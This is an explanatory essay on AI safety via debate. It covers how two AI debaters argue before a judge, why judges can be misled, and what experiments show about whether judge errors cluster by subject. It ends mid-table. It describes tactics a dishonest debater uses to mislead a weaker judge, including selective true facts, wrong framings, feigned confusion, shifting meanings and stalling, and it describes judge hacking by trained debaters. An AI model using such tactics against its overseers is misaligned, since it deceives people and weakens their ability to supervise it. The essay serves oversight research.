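# Restricting AI debates to protect judges from misleading arguments

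## How AI debate works and what it asks of the judge

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems. Two systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and training rewards the system that the judge declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The method's weak point is the judge, who can be persuaded by an argument that is false, irrelevant or misleading. A system that is rewarded for enough of these wins may get good at making such arguments. Researchers have tried to prevent this by limiting which questions the systems debate, which answers count, or what a debater may say in support of an answer.

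Debate is meant to address a problem with human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. Other tasks are beyond their ability, but they can easily recognise success, as when a robot does a backflip. For a third kind of task, a person can neither do the work nor tell whether the AI did it well. The announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the example of an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains what goes wrong if people rate such work anyway. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. If the raters can't distinguish true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Debate adds a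 second system of equal ability, which is rewarded for pointing out what the rater would have missed.

### The game

In the simplest version, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The rewards are zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

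Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. The judge hadn't thought of that, and now Alaska looks right. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence isn't enough to end it, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali after two statements and of Alaska after three, each time without knowing a fact that mattered. An agent also shouldn't be able to win by changing its answer. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was already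 a sufficient reply to Alaska.

All of this depends on what the three authors call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that at equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that ordinary training can get close to that equilibrium, and that agents at equilibrium will be about as capable as agents trained without safety measures.

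Recent experiments give some reason to doubt the claim but don't settle it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, either the side accusing the real culprit or the side accusing an innocent suspect used a rhetorical trick. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is a real weakness in the judges, but the researchers kept the opponent's speeches unchanged when they added a trick, so the opponent had no chance to expose it, and the central claim is about exposing such tricks. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for the truth gave language models a smaller persuasive advantage than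 it gave human persuaders, possibly because the models were more persuasive in general. That study used conversations rather than debates, so it mostly shows how much work an opponent would have to do.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

The holiday debate leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice, including Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. This might be acceptable if both debaters are strong. All the possible points, replies and replies to replies form a branching tree. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree, which is far too large to show anyone, and a single debate follows one path through it. But strong debaters each steer toward the weakest part of the other's case, so a case that holds up there would probably have held up elsewhere. Go works the same way. Nobody can list all the games that could follow from a position, but one game between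 two strong players is good evidence of which side was better off, and an amateur can count the score.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the problem of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. She has to give a count for each half, and she says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows that the second count is wrong and challenges it. Alice splits that range again, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the two. She claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge works out that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. With a million numbers, the same procedure would take about twenty splits. The judge never has to check that there are four primes up to 8, because Bob would have gained by exposing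 an error there and didn't challenge the count.

The general theorem is that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, however long it takes. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins on question *q* if there is a statement *x* she can make such that, for every reply *y* by Bob, the judge's verdict H(*q*, *x*, *y*) is in her favour. Each further round adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply", and with enough rounds debate covers all of PSPACE. A judge who only checks one agent's answer can answer only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

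The theorem assumes that the judge is a fast algorithm that applies a fixed rule without error or prejudice, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Under similar assumptions, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other identifies a single step as wrong, and the judge inspects that step. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge needs to read only 23 bits. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. A fallible judge is harder to put into a theorem, and the 2018 paper describes its complexity results only as analogies.

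### What the judge has to do

A human judge has to follow rules that may feel unnatural. In competitive debating, a team loses credit for every argument it fails to answer. In AI debate, a debater can win by demonstrating one flaw in the opponent's case, even if the opponent's other points go unanswered. Without this rule, the debate could not stay on a single line of argument. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Alice should win under the rules, but Irving and colleagues suspect that the judge may go on believing the powerful point.

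The judge may also have to rule on material they don't understand. For example, the debate might be about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference, where they agree on three premises about "free functors" and "left adjoints" but Alice denies the conclusion. Someone with basic mathematical knowledge might see that the conclusion follows, even without knowing what a functor is. This example will probably make readers uneasy, and it should, because the judge would miss a hidden flaw in one of those premises unless the other debater pointed it out.

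AI judges have a related problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose solutions to programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model give the verdict. The critic improved verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the judge tended to summarise the critic's speech as testimony instead of checking it. In those pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the study doesn't show which problem kept the critic from helping.

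### How researchers test debate

To check whether a judge chose correctly, researchers need questions with known answers (the ground truth), but debate is meant for questions where no such answer is available. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, dealt with this by training on mathematics problems and keeping the reference answers out of the debate training. They used those answers only to measure how well the solver and the judge performed.

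The experiment also used self-play, in which a single model takes both roles, with different instructions for each, and learns from both. This keeps the sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. The judge was frozen, meaning it received no training while the debaters improved. It was a smaller model that voted eight times on each debate. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. A frozen judge keeps the same blind spots throughout training, and the debaters have thousands of attempts to find them. Learning to win by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

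Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. One expert argues for one answer, the judge may ask questions, and nobody argues the other side. The researchers choose the expert's answer at random from two options, so it is right half the time. They meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF, though *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has much the same structure, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. When judges answered questions about stories they could not read, they were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% of the time with a single human consultant.

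Consultancy may be too weak a baseline for debate, since it forces the expert to defend a falsehood in half the cases. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore also tests an open version, in which the consultant picks its own answer. The AI judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When a second model argued against the choice, the judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also doubted somewhat more of the right ones. Neither this experiment nor the one with human debaters involved training AI debaters, and the theory predicts accurate verdicts only once training has converged.

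### Three things a designer can restrict

Formally, the game has a set of questions, a set of answers and a set of statements, and a designer can shrink any of the three. A subject restriction limits which questions the systems may debate. For example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) allows conceptual and empirical questions about AI research but excludes value judgements, to focus on questions where people have less systematic bias. An answer restriction fixes the form of the answer, for example to a list of options, a number or a machine-checkable proof. An argument restriction limits what a debater may say to support an answer. Michael and colleagues allowed their debaters 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story, certified as genuine.

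These restrictions are largely independent of each other. Allowing only "yes" or "no" as answers to a question about the ethics of abortion leaves the subject unrestricted, so debaters can mislead the judge as freely as before. A debate on a safe subject such as arithmetic can still run to fifty pages of confusing argument. Restrictions can also reduce coverage, which is the share of the questions a designer cares about that people may still ask the system.

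### When the judge already believes the lie

Irving and colleagues raise the most basic objection to their own proposal: people may believe whatever they want to hear. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, because a debate follows only one line of argument and Bob's may depend on premises that both agents accept but the judge doesn't. Psychologists call the underlying tendency belief bias, which means rating an argument by whether its conclusion seems true instead of whether it follows from the premises. Irving and colleagues think that debate works when the judge is above some threshold of competence, but they don't claim to know whether people reach it. They suggest that if people reach it only for some questions, knowing which ones may be enough.

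Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. The share who picked the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, while a single consultant produced no improvement. So debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

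The most important safety question is how debate fails when the judge isn't good enough. "AI safety via debate" (2018) says that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." It proposes that judges reward an agent for admitting it doesn't know, provided that it can defend the admission. Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. The reward can't be too generous, because debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything. Designers would notice if Alice always pleaded ignorance, but they might miss cases where she should have done so and Bob couldn't show it.

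## What makes an argument misleading

A debater can win with the wrong answer without lying. Suppose two debaters argue over whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. The one arguing for Sydney might point out that it is the country's largest city and has its most famous buildings. Both statements are true, and a judge who doesn't know the answer will probably lean towards Sydney. It therefore makes sense to define a misleading argument as one that moves the judge away from the correct answer, whether or not its statements are true.

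On this definition, a false argument isn't always misleading. If the debater for Canberra claims that it is bigger than Sydney, the claim is false but pushes the judge towards the right answer. A true argument can also fail to persuade without being misleading. The Seat of Government Act of 1908 placed the capital in the Canberra district, but citing the Act may not change the view of a judge who has never heard of it.

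Honest mistakes are harder to separate from lies because they can have the same effect. A debater that sincerely believes the Australian parliament still meets in Melbourne, as it did until 1927, will mislead the judge as much as a liar would. Both also receive the same training reward, since it depends only on who wins, and this is one way judge hacking can begin. Under questioning, a mistaken debater will usually answer directly, while a dishonest one has a reason to avoid the question.

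Whether an argument is misleading depends on its effect on the judge at the end of the debate. Most hard questions have some good evidence for the wrong answer, and a true fact that sways the judge for one turn does no harm if the next turn shows how much weight it deserves. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If every new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, the debate isn't working.

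### The case for relying on the opponent

Debate's main protection against misleading arguments is the opponent, who gains by exposing them. For this protection to work, four things have to be true:

1. The opponent notices the misleading move and knows what is wrong with it.
2. The opponent can explain the problem in terms the judge understands.
3. The opponent has enough turns and words left to explain it.
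4. The judge gives the explanation the weight it deserves.

If all of these hold, misleading moves will usually backfire, and debaters that train against each other should stop using them. The opponent has a motive to expose such moves, but that doesn't guarantee that it can put the problem into words or that the judge will be fair-minded. The 2018 paper's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, in effect assumes that these conditions hold often enough.

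If the opponent fails to challenge a misleading claim, the judge may end up worse off than with no opponent, because judges in a debate treat silence as agreement. In a reply to abramdemski (2020) in *How should AI debate be judged?*, Christiano wrote that if neither debater has challenged anything, the judge should assume that each could have defended its statements. This rule is sensible when the opponent has no objection, but it makes the judge more confident in a misleading claim when the opponent is silent because it is confused or has run out of space to respond.

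### Human debates at OpenAI

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for the AI systems. One debater defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse one. In the early debates they took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time.

The researchers first planned to show the transcripts to paid online workers, but the workers rushed. They then switched to able, motivated judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when these judges spent about an hour on them.

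Barnes and colleagues give no accuracy figure for these debates, and they looked for questions that attentive people often get wrong, so their experience can't tell us how often judges fail in general. It is better evidence of how judges fail, because the judges were trying hard and the honest debater understood the subject. Many of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, and it melts into that same weight of water.)

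### Falsehoods the judge already believes

An argument can mislead by repeating a false belief that the judge already holds. Many people, for example, think that summer comes because the Earth is then closer to the Sun. A debater needs no evidence to convince a judge who already believes this. The opponent can easily see the error and reply in one sentence that Australia has winter during the northern summer, though both hemispheres are then the same distance from the Sun. The outcome then depends on whether the judge gives this reply due weight, and the judge may not. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists a preference for answers that confirm one's own false beliefs among the known biases of people who rate AI outputs.

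### True statements with a false implication

The Sydney argument works by implication, since a reader who hears "largest and most famous" infers that Sydney is the capital. The only experiment in the 2018 paper tested something similar with handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and each claimed that it showed a particular digit. They took turns revealing bright pixels, six in all, to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from six random bright pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. Neither program could lie about a pixel, but a dishonest one could choose pixels that suggested the wrong digit.

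The honest program won on 88.9% of images, even though its opponent could try all nine wrong digits. On the other 11.1%, the dishonest program won by revealing only true pixels, most often by passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rules allowed only bright pixels to be revealed. An honest program could have disproved an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a bright one. So this restriction on arguments helped the dishonest program by blocking a valid rebuttal.

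### A model in which nobody lies

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study this situation mathematically. In their model, which they call feature debate, the world is a long list of facts, or features, and the correct answer depends on some of them. Each debater reveals N features, one per turn. The model leaves out lies, on the grounds that the opponent could point one out and the judge could check it. The judge is close to ideal. It knows in advance how probable every possible world is, updates on each fact without error and ends with the average answer over the worlds that remain possible. Its one failing is that it treats the revealed facts as if they had turned up at random, although the debaters chose them.

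If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the debate always ends with the correct answer, because either debater can reveal them all alone. If it depends on N + 1 features, the judge can be completely wrong.

The problem is easiest to see when one side has more to prove. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all five of its supports are sound. All five are, but the judge thinks each is as likely to be sound as not, and so starts out believing there is a 1 in 32 chance that the bridge is safe. With three turns, the honest debater can show that three supports are sound, which raises the judge's estimate to 1 in 4. The opponent only has to talk about something else for the judge to end up wrongly believing that the bridge is probably unsafe.

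Selected facts can also push a neutral judge to the wrong side. When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) change by simple addition:

log-odds after *n* facts = log-odds at the start + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ

Each *e* is the logarithm of the ratio between the fact's probability if the answer is yes and its probability if the answer is no. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, which is easier to follow in an example.

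Suppose a judge has to decide whether a used car is reliable, and starts at 50%, or odds of 1:1. The car has ten dull good signs, such as regular oil changes and evenly worn tyres. Each is twice as likely in a reliable car, so it doubles the odds. The car also has three striking bad signs, such as an old gearbox repair. Each is four times as likely in an unreliable car, so it divides the odds by four. All thirteen signs together give odds of 2¹⁰ ÷ 4³, or 16:1, a 94% chance that the car is reliable. But each debater has only three turns, and the one arguing against the car speaks first.

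| Turn | Fact revealed | Odds that the car is reliable | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 1:1 | 50% |
| 1 | Bad sign | 1:4 | 20% |
| 2 | Good sign | 1:2 | 33% |
| 3 | Bad sign | 1:8 | 11% |
| 4 | Good sign | 1:4 | 20% |
| 5 | Bad sign | 1:16 | 6% |
| 6 | Good sign | 1:8 | 11% |

The judge hears no false statements but ends at 11%, and seven good signs are never mentioned. The honest debater would need six turns to bring the judge back to 50% and a seventh to go above it, by which time the opponent would have run out of bad signs. If the judge had started at 20% instead of 50%, the honest debater would need two more turns to overcome that mistaken prior belief.

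Kovařík and Carey's scoring rule makes this worse because it rewards each debater for how close its answer is to the judge's final belief. In the car example, both debaters therefore do best by answering 11%. If both give that answer, they don't disagree, and nothing in the debate would show that it is wrong.

One suggested check is to swap the order of the speakers. If the outcome changes a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. This check wouldn't detect the problem in the car example, because the order of independent facts makes no difference. Knowing that there were thirteen relevant facts would help the judge more. If both debaters lead with their strongest evidence, the seven unheard facts could at best double the odds seven times, from 1:8 to 16:1, so the judge would know that the question was still open.

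This example is a limited guide to real debates, because real debaters can summarise and these can't. An honest debater could say that there are ten good signs and three bad ones, and that the good outweigh the bad. Irving and colleagues propose handling combined evidence this way, with one debater giving a summary and the other free to challenge any part of it. They say that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, as log-odds do, but they aren't sure about other cases. Kovařík and Carey also consider such high-level claims critical to the success of debate. They prove, using their model, that a ban on lying isn't enough when debaters can only list facts and have few turns. They don't establish how often ordinary debates go wrong this way.

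### A framework that divides the problem wrongly

In an old riddle, three guests pay $10 each for a hotel room. The manager realises that the room costs only $25 and gives a porter $5 to return. The porter hands each guest $1 and keeps $2. A debater who wants to convince the judge that a dollar has vanished could argue that each guest has paid $9, which makes $27, and the porter has $2, which makes $29, so one of the original $30 is missing.

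All of these figures are correct, so the opponent can't refute the argument by disputing any of them. The mistake is adding the porter's $2 to the $27, which already includes it. The guests paid $27, of which the hotel has $25 and the porter has $2. To show this, the opponent has to replace the whole calculation with another one.

Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often divided the problem in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. The debate seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack that case than when the honest debater built a case. This is a particular problem for debate, whose usual strength is narrowing the dispute to one small claim, because here the small claims are true. The honest debater may see what is wrong and still find it hard to explain, because the judge has to give up an existing way of thinking about the problem.

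AI judges may be especially easy to sway with a misleading framework, because they don't always apply a fixed standard of their own. Feng and colleagues had language models compare pairs of answers to the same question and found that the models' criteria seemed to change from pair to pair. When a model wrote down its criteria once for each question and reused them, its inconsistent verdicts fell by 16.1%. The study didn't test deliberate attempts to impose a misleading framework, so the effect in a debate could be larger or smaller.

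### Evasion

The clearest example of evasion comes from an OpenAI debate about a melting iceberg. The honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asking what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. The dishonest debater then asked a new question about why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities.

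Avoiding a question by asking for clarification is hard to punish, because a sincere debater might ask for the same clarification. The honest debater could explain what is happening, but has to use a turn, and perhaps another, to repeat the question. The judges in these debates found it hard to keep track of which questions the debaters had answered. Barnes and colleagues say that each side often ended up repeating versions of its most persuasive point.

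The digit experiment gives a rough idea of how much a debater can gain by not committing to an answer. When the dishonest program didn't have to name its digit in advance, the honest program's win rate with six pixels fell from 88.9% to 74.4%. Some of that drop probably occurred because the judge then had to choose among all ten digits instead of two.

### Terms that change their meaning

OpenAI's researchers considered stricter formats that would force debaters to commit to specific claims, but this revealed a problem with ambiguous wording. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, which makes water spill over the side.

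If "the iceberg" means only the ice that remains, the first step is true, but the water needn't spill, because the air was taking up space before it escaped. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater can defend either step by picking the meaning that makes it true. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one.

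The honest debater can ask which meaning the opponent intends, which might settle the matter if there were only two. But the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" had many. It could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the larger displacement caused by the ice's weight, and it could even include the air that the iceberg displaces. Debaters had too little space to rule out all of these readings. The honest debater could point out that the opponent had used the phrase differently before, but this didn't work reliably. The judge also can't rule against anyone who says something ambiguous, because honest debaters inevitably do so too. The honest debater in this situation sees the trick but can't explain it, which is why OpenAI's later rules included a form of cross-examination.

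Displacement is a fairly simple idea that most judges can follow. Barnes and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse with concepts that are new to the judge.

### Confident tone and sheer bulk

Some misleading arguments persuade through features that have no bearing on the answer, such as how confident a debater sounds. Suppose one debater says the answer is certainly A, and the other says it is probably B, with about 70% confidence. The second debater may be describing the evidence accurately, but the judge may still find the first more convincing, even after the second points out the overconfidence. Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state how confident they are in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater overstates it. This gives the opponent something definite to expose, but the judge must still weigh probabilities, which people often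 find difficult.

Even the order of the answers can change an AI judge's verdict. When Feng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs, and the weaker Llama 3 8B did so on 76.2%. Kovařík and Carey also mention bribes and threats, which can work even if the debater can't follow through, as long as the judge believes them.

An argument can also mislead through its volume. A debater can raise ten objections in a turn that leaves the opponent room to answer only two. In principle, exposing one flaw should be enough for the opponent to win, but the judge may still feel that eight objections went unanswered. Feng and colleagues note that human raters may also miss subtle errors in long answers. Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it is so long that even the opponent can't find the faulty step.

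Feature debate has a simple version of the same tactic. Suppose the car has a warning light on, but only because of a faulty sensor. If the dishonest debater reveals the light, the honest one has to use a turn to reveal the sensor. Both facts are true, and together they leave the judge where it started, with one turn fewer. Kovařík and Carey show that a debater with enough such problems to raise can stall until the judge runs out of patience. In a harsher version, each problem takes several turns to explain away.

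Longer debates would help the honest debater in the used-car example, but they are a poor defence against stalling, because the dishonest debater can influence how many turns the honest one needs. Human judges also have limited patience and memory. Irving and colleagues worry that a person might be able to check every step of a hundred-statement debate but not follow the whole.

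## How often judges are misled, and on which subjects

Limiting debates to safe subjects helps only if judges make most of their mistakes on particular subjects. Suppose debates cover ten subjects equally often and judges get 20% of the debates wrong. If judges are always wrong on two subjects and always right on the rest, a designer can remove every error by excluding those two, which eliminates a fifth of the debates. If judges are instead wrong 20% of the time on every subject, excluding any two eliminates just as many debates and leaves the error rate at 20%.

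Mistakes may depend on the judge's prior beliefs, or on the judge's ability relative to the debaters, rather than on the subject. These factors are hard to separate from the subject. Someone who distrusts vaccines will probably make more mistakes about vaccines than about bridges, while a doctor judging the same debates might make more mistakes about bridges.

### Reading, closed-book and image questions

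In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, using language models as judges. Some questions were about a passage that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Others were closed-book questions, in areas such as mathematics and logic, or questions about images. When the researchers randomly chose which answer the consultant argued for, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of question.

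Because that kind of consultancy is a weak baseline, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also had the judges answer alone. The judges did better with debate than alone on the reading questions with a hidden passage, but results on the other questions were mixed.

This difference is better explained by the debaters having information the judge lacked on the reading questions than by the subjects themselves. The debaters could tell the judge what the passage said, which would help whatever the passage was about. On a closed-book mathematics question, the judge already has the whole problem and needs help checking the reasoning. A designer who approved "reading" and excluded "mathematics" because of these results would in effect be sorting questions by who can see the evidence.

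The gap in ability between judge and debaters also mattered. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or when the same model played both roles. Carro and colleagues take this to mean that debate works best when the gap is moderate. That seems plausible, since a very weak judge can't follow the arguments and an equally able one has little to learn from them. But the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so what counts as a moderate gap may have changed.

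### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

A subject restriction would probably exclude topics on which many people hold strong and mistaken opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on two such topics, COVID-19 and climate change. Human judges decided whether factual claims were true after either a debate between two AI advisers or a conversation with one (consultancy). Debate beat consultancy by 4–10% across the two topics.

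For the COVID-19 claims, the researchers surveyed 650 people and chose judges with clearly mainstream or sceptical views. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Sixty-eight people, half of them sceptics, judged 448 consultancy sessions, and 51 people judged 448 debates. The AI advisers could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges couldn't look anything up.

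After the debates, people gave the right verdict 70.1% of the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. The two groups were about equally accurate after a debate, so the smaller advantage for sceptics doesn't show that they are harder to convince. The odds that a mainstream judge was right were 1.10 times those of a sceptic (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.71). With a single consultant, mainstream judges did somewhat worse than sceptics (0.70 times the odds, interval 0.42 to 1.10), so they had more to gain from debate. Neither difference is statistically significant, because both intervals include 1.

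Prior belief may have mattered so little because the claims were much narrower than the beliefs. One claim was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, and distrusting vaccines gives a person no reason to believe or doubt that.

Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from the debate judges' selection and practice. The researchers picked them from people who had already done the consultancy sessions, and favoured those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

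A common measure of judges' confidence is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always saying "50%" scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, but consultancy, in which they talked to one adviser, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges in consultancy would therefore have scored better by always saying "50%".

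Debate beat consultancy on both topics, but the results can't show which topic is more dangerous. About four in five of the climate claims collected for AI judges were true, so a judge could score about 80% on that set by believing every claim.

### Judges corrected and judges led astray

Overall accuracy can rise even when debate misleads many judges, for example if it corrects thirty and misleads twenty. Carro and colleagues can separate these effects because they asked people for their answer before and after seeing the arguments. Their five experiments had 507 human participants, including a group of 92 who read a debate and a group of 80 who questioned a single consultant. Claude Opus 4.5 generated all the arguments. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

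| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right at the start | 38 | 41 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Right at the end | 53 | 39 |

Debate misled about one in ten of the judges who started with the right answer, and consultancy misled more than four in ten. Debate also corrected about a third of those who started out wrong. Of the 39 people who were wrong after the debate, 35 had also been wrong before it. Misleading arguments may have affected more than the other four, because some of the 35 may have begun to doubt their answer before the dishonest debater persuaded them to keep it.

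Judges were much more accurate when their general belief about the topic was correct. For example, a judge might falsely believe that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and then have to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Judges with a correct general belief were right 61.7% of the time before the debate and 70.2% afterwards. Those with a false general belief improved more, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but were still 26 percentage points behind and below chance.

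Unlike the COVID-19 claims, these questions were designed so that the false general belief supported the false answer. For example, someone who believed that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft would conclude that there had been nothing to ban. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement with Rahman and colleagues. A false belief is dangerous when it bears directly on the question, which is hard to predict from a person's general outlook.

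Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to other questions on the same topic. After the debate about the ban, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Here, 58.4% of judges chose the right answer, almost the same share as when the question matched the debate. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so guessing can't be ruled out.

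### Do mistakes cluster by topic?

The most direct evidence on clustering comes from the AI judges in the same study. The intraclass correlation measures how alike verdicts on the same topic are. It is 0 if two verdicts on one topic are no more alike than two on different topics, and 1 if judges are always right on some topics and always wrong on the rest. Carro and colleagues found a value of 0.04 or less for single AI judges.

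To see what this means for a subject restriction, we can convert it into differences in accuracy. If judges are right with an average probability *p*, then

variance between topics = intraclass correlation × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 80% and a correlation of 0.04, the variance is 0.0064 and the standard deviation is 0.08, so accuracy on a typical topic would be within about 8 points of the average. If accuracy across topics follows a bell curve, a designer who knew exactly which half of the topics were safest and allowed only those would raise accuracy by about 6 points, a small gain for giving up half the coverage.

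However, I would not treat this as a general result about subjects, for two reasons. First, all ten topics were scientific or technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. A restriction would more likely separate subjects like arithmetic and ethics, which could differ far more. Second, the researchers instructed many of the AI judges to hold a particular belief, and half of the judges on each topic were told to believe something false. People ordinarily have many false beliefs about some topics and few about others, which may be the main reason that mistakes cluster. Giving the same proportion of judges a false belief on every topic removes that difference.

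The same debates affected AI judges differently. Without a planted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. With planted beliefs, debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it already held. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when its belief was false.

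A belief assigned to a model in its instructions is a poor imitation of a human belief. The instructions told the model to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons, and a model might follow either instruction over the other. Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges human backgrounds and beliefs, and their judges were more accurate than a judge without them (78.5% compared with 69.8%).

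### The same subject with different judges

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of models, three of them on the same competitive programming problems. If the subject decided how well debate works, those three pairings would have similar results. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-2. The judge always saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no hidden information to reveal.

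The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't get a high score by approving everything. The last column shows how many points (out of 100) this score changed when they added a critic to consultancy.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with critic |
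|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
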